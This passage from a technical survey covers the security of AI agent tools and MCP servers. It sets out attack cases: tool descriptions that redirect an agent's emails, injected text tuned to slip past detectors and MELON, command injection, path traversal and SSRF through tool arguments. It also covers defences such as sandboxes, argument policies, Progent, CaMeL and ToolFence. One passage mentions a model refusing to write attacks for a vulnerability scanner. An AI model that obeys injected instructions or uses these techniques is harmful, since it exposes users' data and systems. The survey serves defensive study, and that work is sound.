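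Langflow has needed so many repairs in so short a time that updating, though necessary, may not keep an exposed installation safe. Operators should also keep it off the public internet, switch off automatic login, and store as few keys in it as possible. Users can also fall behind on updates without knowing it. Poireault (2026) reports in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that, according to Pillar Security, the developers of the coding agent OpenCode repaired a critical flaw without announcing it.

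### What each control blocks

No single control covers all four routes. The table shows what each does by itself:

| Control | Shell syntax in an argument | Dangerous option | File that runs later | Start command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument list without a shell | Blocks it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Rules on each program's options | No effect if a shell reads the text | Blocks options outside the rules | No effect | Helps if the rules cover the whole command |
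| No interpreters on the allowlist | No effect if a shell reads the text | Removes many dangerous programs | No effect | Also blocks many ordinary servers |
| Protected configuration files | No effect | No effect | Blocks changes to the protected files | Blocks changes through a file, but not through a web request |
| Sandbox | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage if the file runs inside | Limits the damage if the server runs inside |

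An argument list gives no protection if its first item is a shell, because the shell will interpret the text it receives. Developers therefore also have to restrict which programs may run.

Rules on options should state what is permitted. Trail of Bits considers it impractical to block every dangerous option, since common programs have hundreds of them and new versions can add more. The shop's agent needs to look through logs, so a developer could write the search command and let the model supply only a phrase:

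```
["rg", "--fixed-strings", "--max-count", "50",
 "--", phrase, "/srv/shop/logs/today.log"]
```

The model can't add an option, because the phrase comes after the separator. It can't choose another file either. The search still returns whatever the log contains, so the shop has to keep passwords and private customer details out of the log.

An interpreter, such as a shell or Python, is a program that runs code written in a particular language. If the allowlist includes one, an attacker can use it to run nearly anything that the agent's account permits. Package runners such as `npx` and test programs such as `go test` carry the same risk. The shop can leave all of these off its list, but a coding agent usually needs some of them because testing a program means running it. If the agent can write and run tests, it can run any code it writes, and restricting the options of `go test` won't prevent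 that.

To protect configuration files, the agent program has to identify which files other programs run or take commands from. Cantina suggests listing these files for the editor, the project and the user's account, and watching them for unexpected changes. The list will probably have gaps, as the planted `npx.exe` shows. The agent program can reduce the risk by letting the agent write only in the project folder and never starting a program from that folder automatically.

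### Containing a tool that may run anything

`run_command` is meant to run whatever the model writes, including a second command after a semicolon, any option and any interpreter, so it has no injection flaw to repair. Checking whether a command looks malicious may stop careless attacks, but the developers haven't defined which commands the tool should refuse. They can only limit what a command can access.

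Trail of Bits considers a sandbox the most effective defence for agents that run commands. The sandbox can be a container, which has its own files and network settings but shares the core of the operating system with the rest of the computer. Developers can also use restrictions built into the operating system, such as Landlock on Linux. A virtual machine provides stronger isolation because it runs a separate operating system. NVIDIA recommends isolated virtual machines with limited outgoing network access for agents that work without supervision.

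The sandbox should contain no secrets. A program normally inherits settings from the program that starts it, and these often include passwords and keys. Cantina warns that a local MCP server can get access to cloud credentials, source code and databases this way. A sandbox that blocks the shop's private folders but passes on the database password would still leave the customer table exposed if programs inside the sandbox could reach the database.

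It should also have no network connection unless the task needs one. Suppose the shop converts each attachment in a new sandbox that contains only that attachment. An attacker who gets a command to run there can read their own attachment but can't attack other machines over the network. The shop deletes the sandbox after the conversion, so the attacker can't leave a program behind for the next ticket.

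The converted file leaves the sandbox, though, and the attacker may control its contents. It could contain another injection or a malicious document, so the shop should treat it as suspiciously as the original attachment. The program that collects the file also has to check that it is an ordinary file and not a link to something outside the sandbox.

Searching the logs needs a different sandbox, because the logs contain information about other customers. Even without a network connection, a command could print that information as its result. The agent program would pass the result to the model, which could email it with `send_message`, since that tool runs outside the sandbox. The shop has to limit either what the log search can return or whom the agent can email afterwards.

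Coding agents are harder to contain because they often need the internet to download packages and a key to upload finished work. The developer can allow connections only to a chosen package directory, but an attacker may have published a package there. A small program outside the sandbox can hold the key and upload work to only one repository. An attacker could still tamper with the code before the upload, so somebody has to review the code before it runs anywhere with more access.

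A sandbox can have flaws of its own, and *Security Best Practices* advises keeping it up to date. The shop could avoid much of this work by replacing `run_command` with a `convert_attachment` tool and a `search_logs` tool, which would do the only two jobs it wanted `run_command` for. The conversion should still run in a sandbox, because a malicious attachment could exploit a flaw in the converter without manipulating the model.

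## Scans of published and running tool servers

Vulnerability reports can't show how common flaws are, because researchers choose which servers to examine and rarely report the ones they failed to break. A scan applies the same test to many servers. Some scans analyse published source code, while others run the servers or send requests to them over the internet. Their results range from one flaw per 376 repositories to flaws in more than four out of ten servers, largely because they count different things.

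### Following an argument to its sink

Many scans use taint analysis, a form of static analysis that follows values through a program's source code. The analysis marks every value that an outsider can influence as tainted, along with anything computed from it. It raises an alert if a tainted value reaches a dangerous operation without passing a suitable check. Suppose the shop's `convert_attachment` tool worked like this:

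```
name = file name from the tool call      tainted
path = "/srv/shop/tickets/" + name       tainted, because it contains name
the shell runs "convert " + path         sink
```

The analysis would raise an alert for command injection. If the developer passed the path as a separate item in an argument list, that alert would disappear, but one for path traversal might remain.

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) gives the example of a charting server with a tool that passed the model's chart specification straight to `eval`, a function that runs text as Python code.

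The hard part is deciding which checks make a value safe. An analysis that recognises too few checks would raise alerts about safe code, but one that accepts any comparison with the permitted folder's name would miss the sibling-folder mistake in Anthropic's filesystem server.

### How VIPER-MCP confirms a flaw

An alert may also be false because the attacker's value can't get through in practice. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, therefore follow taint analysis with a live test. Their system looks for command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery (SSRF), which makes a server fetch an address chosen by the attacker. It works in four steps:

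1. Taint analysis traces tool arguments to any of 367 functions that run commands, open files or fetch web addresses.
2. A further analysis identifies which tool contains each suspicious path, so that the attack can aim at the right one.
3. A model writes four prompts that ask for the tool in different ways, for example to diagnose an error. An agent connected to the server receives each prompt, and monitoring code records what reaches the dangerous function.
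4. A model scores whether the agent chose the right tool and how far the harmful value got. The system then rewrites either the request or the value, and tries again.

One of the flaws was in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer inside a container. Its tool `computer_write_file` takes a file's path and contents. The code inserted the path into shell commands that ran with administrator rights. The researchers' prompt asked the agent to save a configuration file, but the path in the prompt contained a second command, which gave the attacker full control inside the container. The tool's description mentions only writing files, so nobody could have found the flaw by reading it.

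Agents often disrupted these attacks by correcting the tool arguments. The attack on a server called context-sync needed a path containing a quotation mark that ended the quoted text early. The agent kept altering the quotation marks and semicolons, and the attack took eight rounds, succeeding after the prompt presented the path as text to be copied exactly. Another server, lanhu-mcp, built a file path from a project number in a web address. The agent kept replacing an obviously wrong number with a normal one until the attacking system hid the path traversal in an otherwise ordinary address. Such corrections may stop a careless attacker, but they are not a dependable defence against one who can retry.

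The prompts in these tests are direct requests for the tool call required for the attack. The tests show that text given to an agent can trigger the flaw, but not that an instruction hidden in a support ticket would divert an agent from its work.

### 106 flaws in 39,884 repositories

Sun and colleagues collected 47,647 public repositories from GitHub and kept the 39,884 that contained MCP servers in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They reported 106 previously unknown flaws, counting a flaw only if the attack had a visible effect. The flaws had received 67 CVE numbers by the time of the paper.

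The paper doesn't divide all 106 flaws by kind, but its list of CVEs has 66 entries:

| Kind of flaw | Entries |
|---|---|
| Command injection | 34 |
| Path traversal | 23 |
| SSRF | 8 |
| SSRF and path traversal | 1 |

The proportions may differ among the flaws without CVE numbers.

Sun and colleagues tested the accuracy of VIPER-MCP on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of such flaws. It confirmed flaws in 120 of the vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms. That is a miss rate of 7.7%, but 67 of the vulnerable servers were included because VIPER-MCP had already found their flaws. If it found all of those again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or about 16%. The researchers attribute the misses to kinds of flaw that the system doesn't look for, such as SQL injection.

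The result also depends heavily on the model that writes the attacks. In a comparison of smaller models on the same 130 vulnerable servers, GPT-5.4-mini triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of them, depending on which model acted as the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered flaws in two at most, because it refused to write the attacks. A scan may therefore find few flaws because its model refused to write attacks.

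### Tests of servers on the public internet

Source code can't show whether a server's operator has put a login in front of it. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) looked for servers running on the public internet, using eleven sources such as server directories and records of web certificates. Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers in four searches in July 2026, then tested 414 of them by sending requests directly to each server, without going through a model.

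Padilla reports 68 flaws that passed a manual check. One was SQL injection in lectorium-corpus-mcp, a document search server that inserted the search text into a SQLite query. When Padilla added an always-true condition, the response became much larger. Padilla didn't read or keep the documents, and the maintainer has released a patch.

Another was SSRF in a server called epwforge, whose `fetch_url` tool accepted any address. Padilla gave it the internal address from which machines in Amazon's cloud obtain their credentials. The response took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for another address. Padilla concludes that the credentials were accessible. The delay suggests that the server tried to contact the address, but it is weaker evidence that the credentials were accessible, because an attempt that got no answer could take just as long.

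#### Logins and open command tools

Of the 414 tested servers, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth, a standard that lets a user log in and grant a program limited access. Some of the 380 used API keys or fixed tokens instead, so not all of them were open to everyone. In the search of 21 July, Padilla found that 106 of the 464 servers confirmed that day (23%) let anyone call their tools without credentials.

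Padilla's choice of servers may also have raised the 91.8% figure. Padilla reports testing only servers with no authentication requirement, but also says that some tested servers used OAuth or keys, which is hard to reconcile. If the tests favoured open servers, the figure overstates how rare OAuth is. However, according to Padilla, an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues checked 7,973 running servers and also found that most lacked OAuth.

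Across the 640 confirmed servers, Padilla also counted 687 tool instances that offered to run shell commands without a login. The count is based on what the tools advertise, such as the name `run_command`, and one server can offer many such tools. In the search of 21 July, 41 servers got the most severe rating, which Padilla associates with open shell access. Strangers could therefore probably use dozens of servers this way at any one time. The code on these servers may work as its developers intended, but it lets anyone on the internet run commands on the machine.

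#### How far to trust the figures

Padilla, an independent researcher, built the testing tools and checked the results alone. Padilla acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias and hasn't yet measured how often the automated tests are wrong. When Padilla wrote the paper, 19 of the 68 advisories were public and the rest were still under embargo, so other people could check fewer than a third of the findings.

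Repeating the study would be difficult even with full details, because 193 of the 464 servers found on 21 July had disappeared three days later. The study also leaves out servers that run on a user's own computer, which may be the majority.

### 253 flaws in 118 servers

Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues report the highest rate in *ToFu* (October 2026). They used fuzzing, or running a program many times with unusual inputs. Ordinary fuzzers mostly look for crashes, but a file tool that opens a forbidden file may return the file's contents without any error.

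ToFu therefore takes its tests from the tool's own description. If the description defines an argument as a path within a workspace, ToFu tries paths that lead out of it and, where possible, observes which files the tool opens. A model matches arguments to a set of 74 prepared checks and suggests the first inputs. Ordinary code then determines whether the tool has failed a check.

ToFu calls each tool directly, without an agent. To justify this, Ananto and colleagues showed that an attacker can ask a model to repeat text formatted as a tool call. Six agent frameworks then treated the repeated text as a real call. This let the attacker choose the exact arguments, so tool developers can't rely on the model to sanitize them.

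The tests produced 508 candidate flaws. The researchers removed 103 that turned out not to be vulnerabilities and 152 duplicates. The remaining 253 were in 118 of the 273 servers:

| Kind of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection | 58 |
| SSRF | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 |

In reflected output, a tool returns hostile text unchanged, which can cause harm if another program displays the text as part of a web page. Log injection lets an attacker add a false entry to a log, for example by putting a line break in an argument. Together, these two flaws make up 68% of the total. They are worth fixing, but most are probably less serious than a flaw that opens private files or runs commands.

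Some of the flaws affected the researchers' own machine during the tests. One server deleted files outside its workspace, and another followed a path out of the notes folder it was supposed to use.

ToFu ran for only a minute on each tool in the main test. Three repeated runs each produced about 430 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three, so a tool that passes one run may fail the next.

### Why the rates differ

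Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, provide another estimate. They used static analysis and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers, in line with Trend Micro's estimate for repositories. The main results compare as follows:

| Study | What it counted | Count | Rate per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | New flaws that a live agent exploited | 106 in 39,884 repositories | 0.27 |
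| Li and Gao | Servers whose code matched a vulnerability rule | 833 among 31,058 successful extractions | 2.7 |
| Hasan and colleagues | Servers with a general vulnerability according to static analysis | 7.2% of 1,899 servers | 7.2 |
| Padilla | Flaws in running servers after a manual check | 68 in 414 servers | 16 |
| Ananto and colleagues | Servers with at least one flaw after a manual check | 118 of 273 servers | 43 |

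The rates for Sun and colleagues and for Padilla count flaws, while the others count servers, and one server can have several flaws.

#### What counts as a flaw

A server can contain a dangerous function call without being vulnerable. About a third of the repositories in Ananto and colleagues' collection contain code that runs commands, but the fuzzer led to only three confirmed command injection flaws in 273 servers. Many of the calls presumably run a fixed command or handle their arguments safely.

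Li and Gao applied a stricter test by checking whether the dangerous code was part of a tool, but they did not run the servers. They used the default rules of Semgrep, a program that searches source code for known patterns. They examined 41 of the flagged servers by hand and found that four were false alarms. They counted an alert as correct if a tool argument reached the dangerous operation without any check.

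Ananto and colleagues ran several analysers on the same 273 servers, and even then the results differed widely:

| Analyser | Method | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | Fuzzing, then manual review | 118 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A model reviews each tool | 119 | 71 |
| CodeQL | General rules for source code | 95 | 56 |
| ToolFuzz | An agent tries to use each tool | 92 | 56 |
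| VIPER-MCP, taint analysis only | Traces arguments to sinks | 48 | 36 |
| VIPER-MCP, confirmed | A live agent exploits the flaw | 11 | 7 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Checks descriptions and compares them with code | 46 | 23 |

At least one of the other analysers flagged 198 of the servers. Many of their alerts weren't about attacks through tool arguments. For example, CodeQL raised 59 alerts on a Google Workspace server about matters such as sensitive values in logs. ToolFuzz looks for tools that don't work properly for an agent, which isn't necessarily a security problem. The number of alerts is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a server is.

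Researchers can also disagree about what a tool is meant to do. VIPER-MCP counted it as an exploit when its agent used a tool that runs AppleScript, the Mac's scripting language, to read a system file of user accounts. ToFu ran the same tool over 2,000 times and reported nothing, because the tool is meant to run scripts. Sun and colleagues say they also exclude such tools, but four of the 11 exploits in this comparison were in tools for running code or commands.

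#### Which servers are in the total

Li and Gao collected 67,057 server entries from six registries, but they scanned code from only four of those registries and couldn't extract tools from many entries. Dividing the 833 servers they flagged by 67,057 therefore gives a misleading rate of 1.2%. Their published rates, from 1.2% to 4.44% depending on the registry, are based on 31,058 successful extractions. The 833 may include duplicates, because some entries in different registries point to the same repository.

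Ananto and colleagues began with 13,875 records and kept only repositories with at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. They found tools in 1,404 Python and JavaScript repositories, but only 273 had a tool that ran successfully in the test environment. The 118 vulnerable servers were among these 273, which may not be typical. Even if none of the other repositories had a flaw, the 118 would be 8.4% of the 1,404.

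The results from VIPER-MCP and ToFu make it possible to separate the effect of choosing different servers from the effect of requiring different proof. The calculation below uses only the three kinds of flaw that both systems look for, and leaves out the four exploits of tools meant to run code:

```
VIPER-MCP on 39,884 repositories:  106 / 39,884 = 0.27 per 100
VIPER-MCP on the 273 servers:        7 / 273    = 2.6 per 100
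ToFu on the same 273 servers:       74 / 273    = 27 per 100
```

VIPER-MCP's rate is about ten times higher on the 273 servers than in its own scan. One likely reason is that all 273 servers run, whereas Sun and colleagues divide by every repository and don't report how many servers they could start. If only one in five had started, their rate would be about 1.3 per 100 running servers. They also counted only previously unreported flaws.

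ToFu's rate is about ten times higher again on the same servers. ToFu needs only a tool that mishandles a hostile argument, while VIPER-MCP also needs an agent to deliver that argument. In the directus-mcp server, for example, VIPER-MCP's taint analysis found the same SSRF flaw as ToFu, but its agent requested a harmless example address, so VIPER-MCP did not confirm the flaw. A server with that name appears in Sun and colleagues' own list of CVEs, so a different run may well have succeeded. Part of the gap also comes from counting several flaws in one server.

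ToFu's standard is better for deciding what to repair, because another model may pass on the hostile argument unchanged. VIPER-MCP's rate is more useful for judging whether an attacker could exploit a server through an agent today, but the rate is a minimum, because VIPER-MCP's agent can fail where a more persistent attacker would succeed.

### What the scans miss

Servers that need an account or another service are hard to test automatically. Ananto and colleagues ran all 123 tools of a server for Sitecore, a system for managing websites, but only one ever succeeded because the rest couldn't log in. The Google Workspace server had the same problem. Database servers often need a database to connect to, which may be one reason the fuzzing study confirmed no SQL injection. VIPER-MCP doesn't look for it. The published rates are therefore very weak evidence of how common SQL injection is in MCP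 servers.

The fuzzer also tests one call at a time, so it would miss an attack like Cyata's, which needed a sequence of calls to a Git server and a file tool. Ananto and colleagues say that finding such sequences across many tools is an unsolved problem.

A clean scan result can become outdated when someone else takes over a repository. Li and Gao found 304 registry entries whose owners had renamed their GitHub accounts and left the old names available. In another 212 cases, the owner's account no longer existed and its name was also available. An attacker could register one of these names and publish a different server at the address that the registry still lists.

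#### Sound tools and wrong recipients

The largest gap is tools that work correctly but serve the wrong person. Taint analysis can show that an order number reaches a database query, but it can't determine whether the customer who wrote the ticket is allowed to see that order. Sun and colleagues say that VIPER-MCP doesn't cover authorisation errors or other errors in a program's logic.

In a mail tool, for example, the recipient argument is supposed to reach the function that sends the message, so a taint path between them isn't suspicious. A scanner also can't look for a missing check in the code, because the right recipient depends on what the user asked for. Cisco's scanner flags a tool named `send_gmail_message`, but only because its keyword rules match powerful capabilities. Such rules would flag a well-protected mail tool as readily as a dangerous one.

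Scans can find ordinary code flaws in messaging servers. For example, Sun and colleagues list a path traversal flaw in a server called mail-mcp-bridge, but that flaw concerns files, not who receives a message. None of the counts above has a category for a message correctly delivered to an attacker or for a phishing email to a colleague.

Li and Gao showed that an email tool can send a message to the wrong person even when its server's code has no flaw for a scan to find. They connected an agent to a harmless email server and to a second server that they controlled. Their server offered a tool for adding numbers, but the tool's description contained an instruction to send all emails to a different address. When the user asked the agent to send an email, the model read both tools' descriptions and replaced the recipient, without ever calling the addition tool. The attack worked in most of their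 tests on the coding assistants Cursor, Windsurf and Cline.

A scan for malicious descriptions could catch this attack, but Li and Gao's search for suspicious wording flagged only 18 servers, most of them deliberate demonstrations. The same instruction could also arrive in an email or a support ticket, which server scans don't cover.

These scans might find few problems with the tools of the imaginary shop's agent. A scanner that excludes intended behaviour would report neither `run_query` nor `run_command`. `read_file` would pass if its path check were correct. `send_message` would pass if it delivered each email to the address the agent supplied, even if a malicious ticket had led the agent to choose that address.

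## Tests of general safeguards and of rules on arguments

A scan of a mail tool's code can't show whether an agent is writing to the right person, so a safeguard has to check the recipient while the agent runs. Developers can try to stop the model from obeying injected text, which would protect every tool, or they can limit the arguments that each tool accepts. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on AgentDojo and similar benchmarks. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

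### Attacks adapted to each defence

Developers of many defences against prompt injection have reported attack success rates close to zero, but they often measured these with a fixed set of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with attacks chosen and tuned for each one. Ten of the defences target prompt injection, and the other two are meant to stop a chatbot's own users from getting harmful answers.

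For agents, the researchers mainly used an automated search. A model writes several versions of the injected text, a program tries them on the defended agent and scores the results, and the model rewrites the best ones. The search had these success rates:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Separates trusted from untrusted text with markers | Above 95% |
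| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detectors look for injections | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector looks for injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 95% |

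AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences, and Meta SecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

The successful texts often looked harmless. One that got past a detector claimed that company policy required staff to delete a tracking file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. A detector strict enough to catch this would also flag a lot of ordinary office text.

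MELON relies on an injected instruction causing the same tool call even after MELON replaces the user's request with a request for a summary. The attack told the model to ignore the injected instruction if the model was only summarising. Even when the search had no information about MELON, the attack succeeded 76% of the time.

These tests favoured the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and, when attacking a detector, saw its confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who writes to the shop doesn't see that score. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* argues that fixed templates are the more practical attack, because real attackers usually have limited resources and know little about the system. However, if a detector is publicly available, an attacker can practise on their own copy before writing to the shop.

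Attackers can also break defenses without automation. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants. On a selected set of defended tasks, the contestants together broke every task, while the automated search broke 69%. A single contestant would have broken fewer tasks than the whole group did.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. The shop could keep one for that purpose, as long as the safety of its customer data doesn't depend on it.

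### How far better models help

Sakib and colleagues found newer models much better than older ones at ignoring instructions in a tool's output, but the result depends heavily on the attack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested three recent models without any defence. For each benchmark, the table gives the success rate of the type of attack that worked best:

| Benchmark | gpt-5.6-luna | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.8-27B |
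|---|---|---|---|
| WASP (web tasks) | 4.8% | 9.5% | 19.1% |
| AgentDyn (tasks that require changes of plan) | 19.5% | 19.5% | 32.5% |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attacks (harmful actions and data theft) | 50.5% | 52.3% | 79.1% |
| MCPTox (malicious tool descriptions) | 86.9% | 56.5% | 32.5% |
| AgentDojo | 100% | 99.8% | 48.0% |

Reporting the most successful attack makes the models look worse than reporting the average would, and larger models may resist attacks better. Even so, the success rate against gpt-5.6-luna ranges from 5% to 100% across benchmarks, so a good score on one is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

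### A permitted tool with a hostile argument

Developers can limit what an attacker can make a model do by switching off the tools that the task doesn't need. In AgentDojo's tool filter defence, a model selects the tools that the user's request requires before the agent reads any outside data, and the program disables the rest. When *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* tested this filter with GPT-4o, the average attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 15.6% to 2.4%.

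Much of this improvement comes from the benchmark's choice of attacks. *ToolFence* sorted AgentDojo's 629 test cases by the tools they require. In 524 cases, the attacker needed a tool that the user's request did not. In just 85, the attacker could use the same tools with different arguments, such as another recipient or account. The other 20 didn't fit either group. The tool filter was much less effective in those 85 cases. The shop's agent would have the same weakness, because it needs `send_message` to answer every ticket.

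An attacker can also rewrite an injection to suit the permitted tools. If a user is paying a bill, for instance, the injected text can tell the agent to make a payment instead of sending an email. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* used a model to rewrite AgentDojo's attacks in this way. The success rate against the tool filter rose from 1.05% to 3.06%. Against LlamaFirewall, which uses a model to check whether actions fit the user's request, it rose from 0.84% to 3.37%. These rates are still low. The exact figures are uncertain because a model judged whether each rewritten attack had worked.

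Removing one part of a defence at a time gives a clearer result. *ToolFence* did this with Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark with ten kinds of agent. With the full system, 5.1% of attacks succeeded. When the system still checked which tools the agent used but no longer checked sensitive arguments, 24.0% succeeded. Removing the argument checks raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack by only 0.7 percentage points, so the checks interfered with very little legitimate work.

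### Fixed rules on arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a program that sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments:

```
allow send_message when recipient == "ana@home.example"
```

A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match text against a pattern. Progent finds the rules for the tool and applies any that forbid the call before any that allow it. If no rule applies, it blocks the call and sends the agent the reason, so that the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

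This check does not use a model. Rewording an injection may change which call the agent attempts, but it does not put the attacker's address on the list. An attacker using the search that defeated the detectors would have to find a harmful call that the rules permit.

Different tasks need different rules, so Progent also has a model write rules from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

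A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P already allows everything that P′ allows. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Replacing "any Slack recipient" with "Alice" meets the condition. Adding permission to send email doesn't, so it needs approval, even if the model proposed it because of an injected message.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Shi and colleagues set the system to approve every proposed expansion of the rules, to imitate a careless user. When they kept the initial rules unchanged during each AgentDojo task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Most of the protection therefore came from rules that the model wrote before it read any untrusted data.

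### Planning before reading untrusted data

The design patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same idea to the whole agent. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Besides the action-selector and plan-then-execute patterns, which suit agents that query databases, they describe four others:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
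|---|---|---|
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | The values that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | A model writes the whole task as a computer program before anything reads untrusted data | The data that the program passes to tools |
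| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into an action | The choice of that action |

For a user who wants today's schedule sent to their boss, a code-then-execute agent might write:

```
schedule = read_calendar(today)
summary  = reading_model("format this as a list", schedule)
send_email("john@company.example", summary)
```

An attacker who adds an event to the calendar can corrupt the summary but can't change the recipient. But if the address had to come from a web page, the attacker could supply it, and the agent would need a separate rule about that argument.

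Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support their patterns with reasoning and ten case studies rather than measured attack rates. They think general-purpose agents built on current models probably cannot be made reliably safe, so all their patterns limit what the agent can do.

CaMeL, which some of the same researchers built in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns and labels each value with its source and permitted readers. An interpreter checks these labels as it runs the program, so a developer can write a rule that private data may go only to people entitled to read it.

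This separation is hard to implement completely. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* describes a case in which a user asked CaMeL to book a restaurant based on its rating. The planning model's program tried to convert text into a number, but the text contained a review as well as the rating, so the conversion failed. The error message quoted the review, which included an instruction to book a hotel. CaMeL sent the error message to the planning model so that it could correct the program, and the model added the hotel booking.

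Planning in advance also makes an agent less flexible, because the planning model can't easily change its program after it runs into unexpected data. The same evaluation compared several systems on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. It measured completed tasks and running time without any attacks:

| System | Attack success | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.6% | 80.4% | 5.0 seconds |
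| Tool filter | 2.4% | 70.1% | 4.3 seconds |
| Progent with rules written by people | 0% | 72.2% | 4.0 seconds |
| Progent with rules written by a model | 2.7% | 77.3% | 16.4 seconds |
| CaMeL | 1.2% | 59.8% | 17.3 seconds |

The researchers switched off the parts of CaMeL that need manual configuration, so it ran without some of its intended protection. Progent, by contrast, had an advantage because the people who wrote its rules knew a lot about the benchmark.

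### Checking where an argument came from

Like PACT, *ToolFence* checks the source of each sensitive argument. It gets its rules from the user's request, which a model translates into permissions before the agent reads anything else. A permission can require an argument to have an exact value from the request or a trusted record, require a value that appears in the output of a particular tool, or let the agent choose freely. Each permission also limits how often the agent may use it and at what stage of the task.

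Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file. The check then requires the recipient's account number to appear in the file tool's output. An account number from an email fails, even if the agent read that email during the same task. But if the attacker can edit the bill, the attacker's account number will pass.

Ordinary code makes these checks. If the agent needs a permission that the rules don't include, a separate model decides whether the user's request justifies adding it. In the ASB test with Llama 3.3 70B, the agent completed 44.3% of its tasks under attack when permissions could be added this way and 35.8% when they couldn't.

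On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence stopped every attack at a small cost in completed tasks:

| System | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.2% | 66.3% | 6.3 seconds |
| ToolFence | 0% | 64.3% | 10.3 seconds |
| CaMeL | 0% | 43.1% | 81.7 seconds |

On a subset of 200 cases, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the unprotected agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. In the GPT-4o evaluation, CaMeL took only about 3.5 times as long, so its slowdown seems to depend greatly on the model and the set-up. ToolFence's developers ran the test that produced the 12.95 figure, and they had a stake in the comparison.

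Estimates of CaMeL's security vary too. Li and colleagues report that the most successful type of AgentDojo attack got past CaMeL 28% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 36% with gpt-5.6-luna. Developers choosing between these systems should test them with the model and tasks they plan to use.

ToolFence was least effective on AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads an attack over several emails, calendar entries and files. Each step can look like a necessary part of the user's task, and the reviewing model may grant too much. With Qwen3-max, attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time under ToolFence, compared with 76.3% without a defence. AgentLAB's attacks were prepared in advance against a different model, so an attacker who adapted them to ToolFence might do better.

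Li and colleagues propose PACE, a system that makes two checks just before a tool runs. The first traces whether untrusted or private data could reach an unsafe operation. The second compares the effects of the call with what the user's request authorised, including the resource, the arguments and the number of uses. With gpt-5.6-luna, PACE reduced the success rate of the best AgentDojo attack from 100% to 8.1%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 73.8% to 72.1%.

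Most of PACE's benefit seems to come from its authorisation check. In a smaller AgentDojo test with Qwen-3.8-27B, each check alone reduced the attack success rate from 37.4% to zero. But the agent completed only 13.6% of its tasks with the data-tracing check alone, compared with 64.6% with the authorisation check alone and 76.8% with no defence. The tested version of PACE can therefore allow a call that the data-tracing check blocks if the authorisation check approves it. Even this version halved the number of completed tasks on a sample from AgentDyn, although the completion rate on the full benchmark fell by less than three percentage points.

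Li and colleagues also ran a search adapted to PACE, with up to 50 attempts for each of 30 targets. It reached 21 targets on an unprotected agent and none with PACE. With so few targets, the true success rate with PACE could be as high as 11.4%. Every target required something the user had not authorised, so the test doesn't cover harm that an attacker can do within the user's permissions.

### A policy for the shop's agent

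A policy for the shop could look like this while the agent answers a ticket from Ana, who has logged in as customer 78:

```
allow run_query when
    query matches ^SELECT status FROM orders
                  WHERE id = [0-9]+ AND customer_id = 78$

allow read_file when
    real location of path is inside /srv/shop/docs/shared
    or inside /srv/shop/docs/customers/78

allow send_message when
    recipient == "ana@home.example"

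allow run_command when
    command has exactly two items
    and item 1 == "convert-attachment"
    and item 2 is in ["attachment-1", "attachment-2"]

refuse every other call
```

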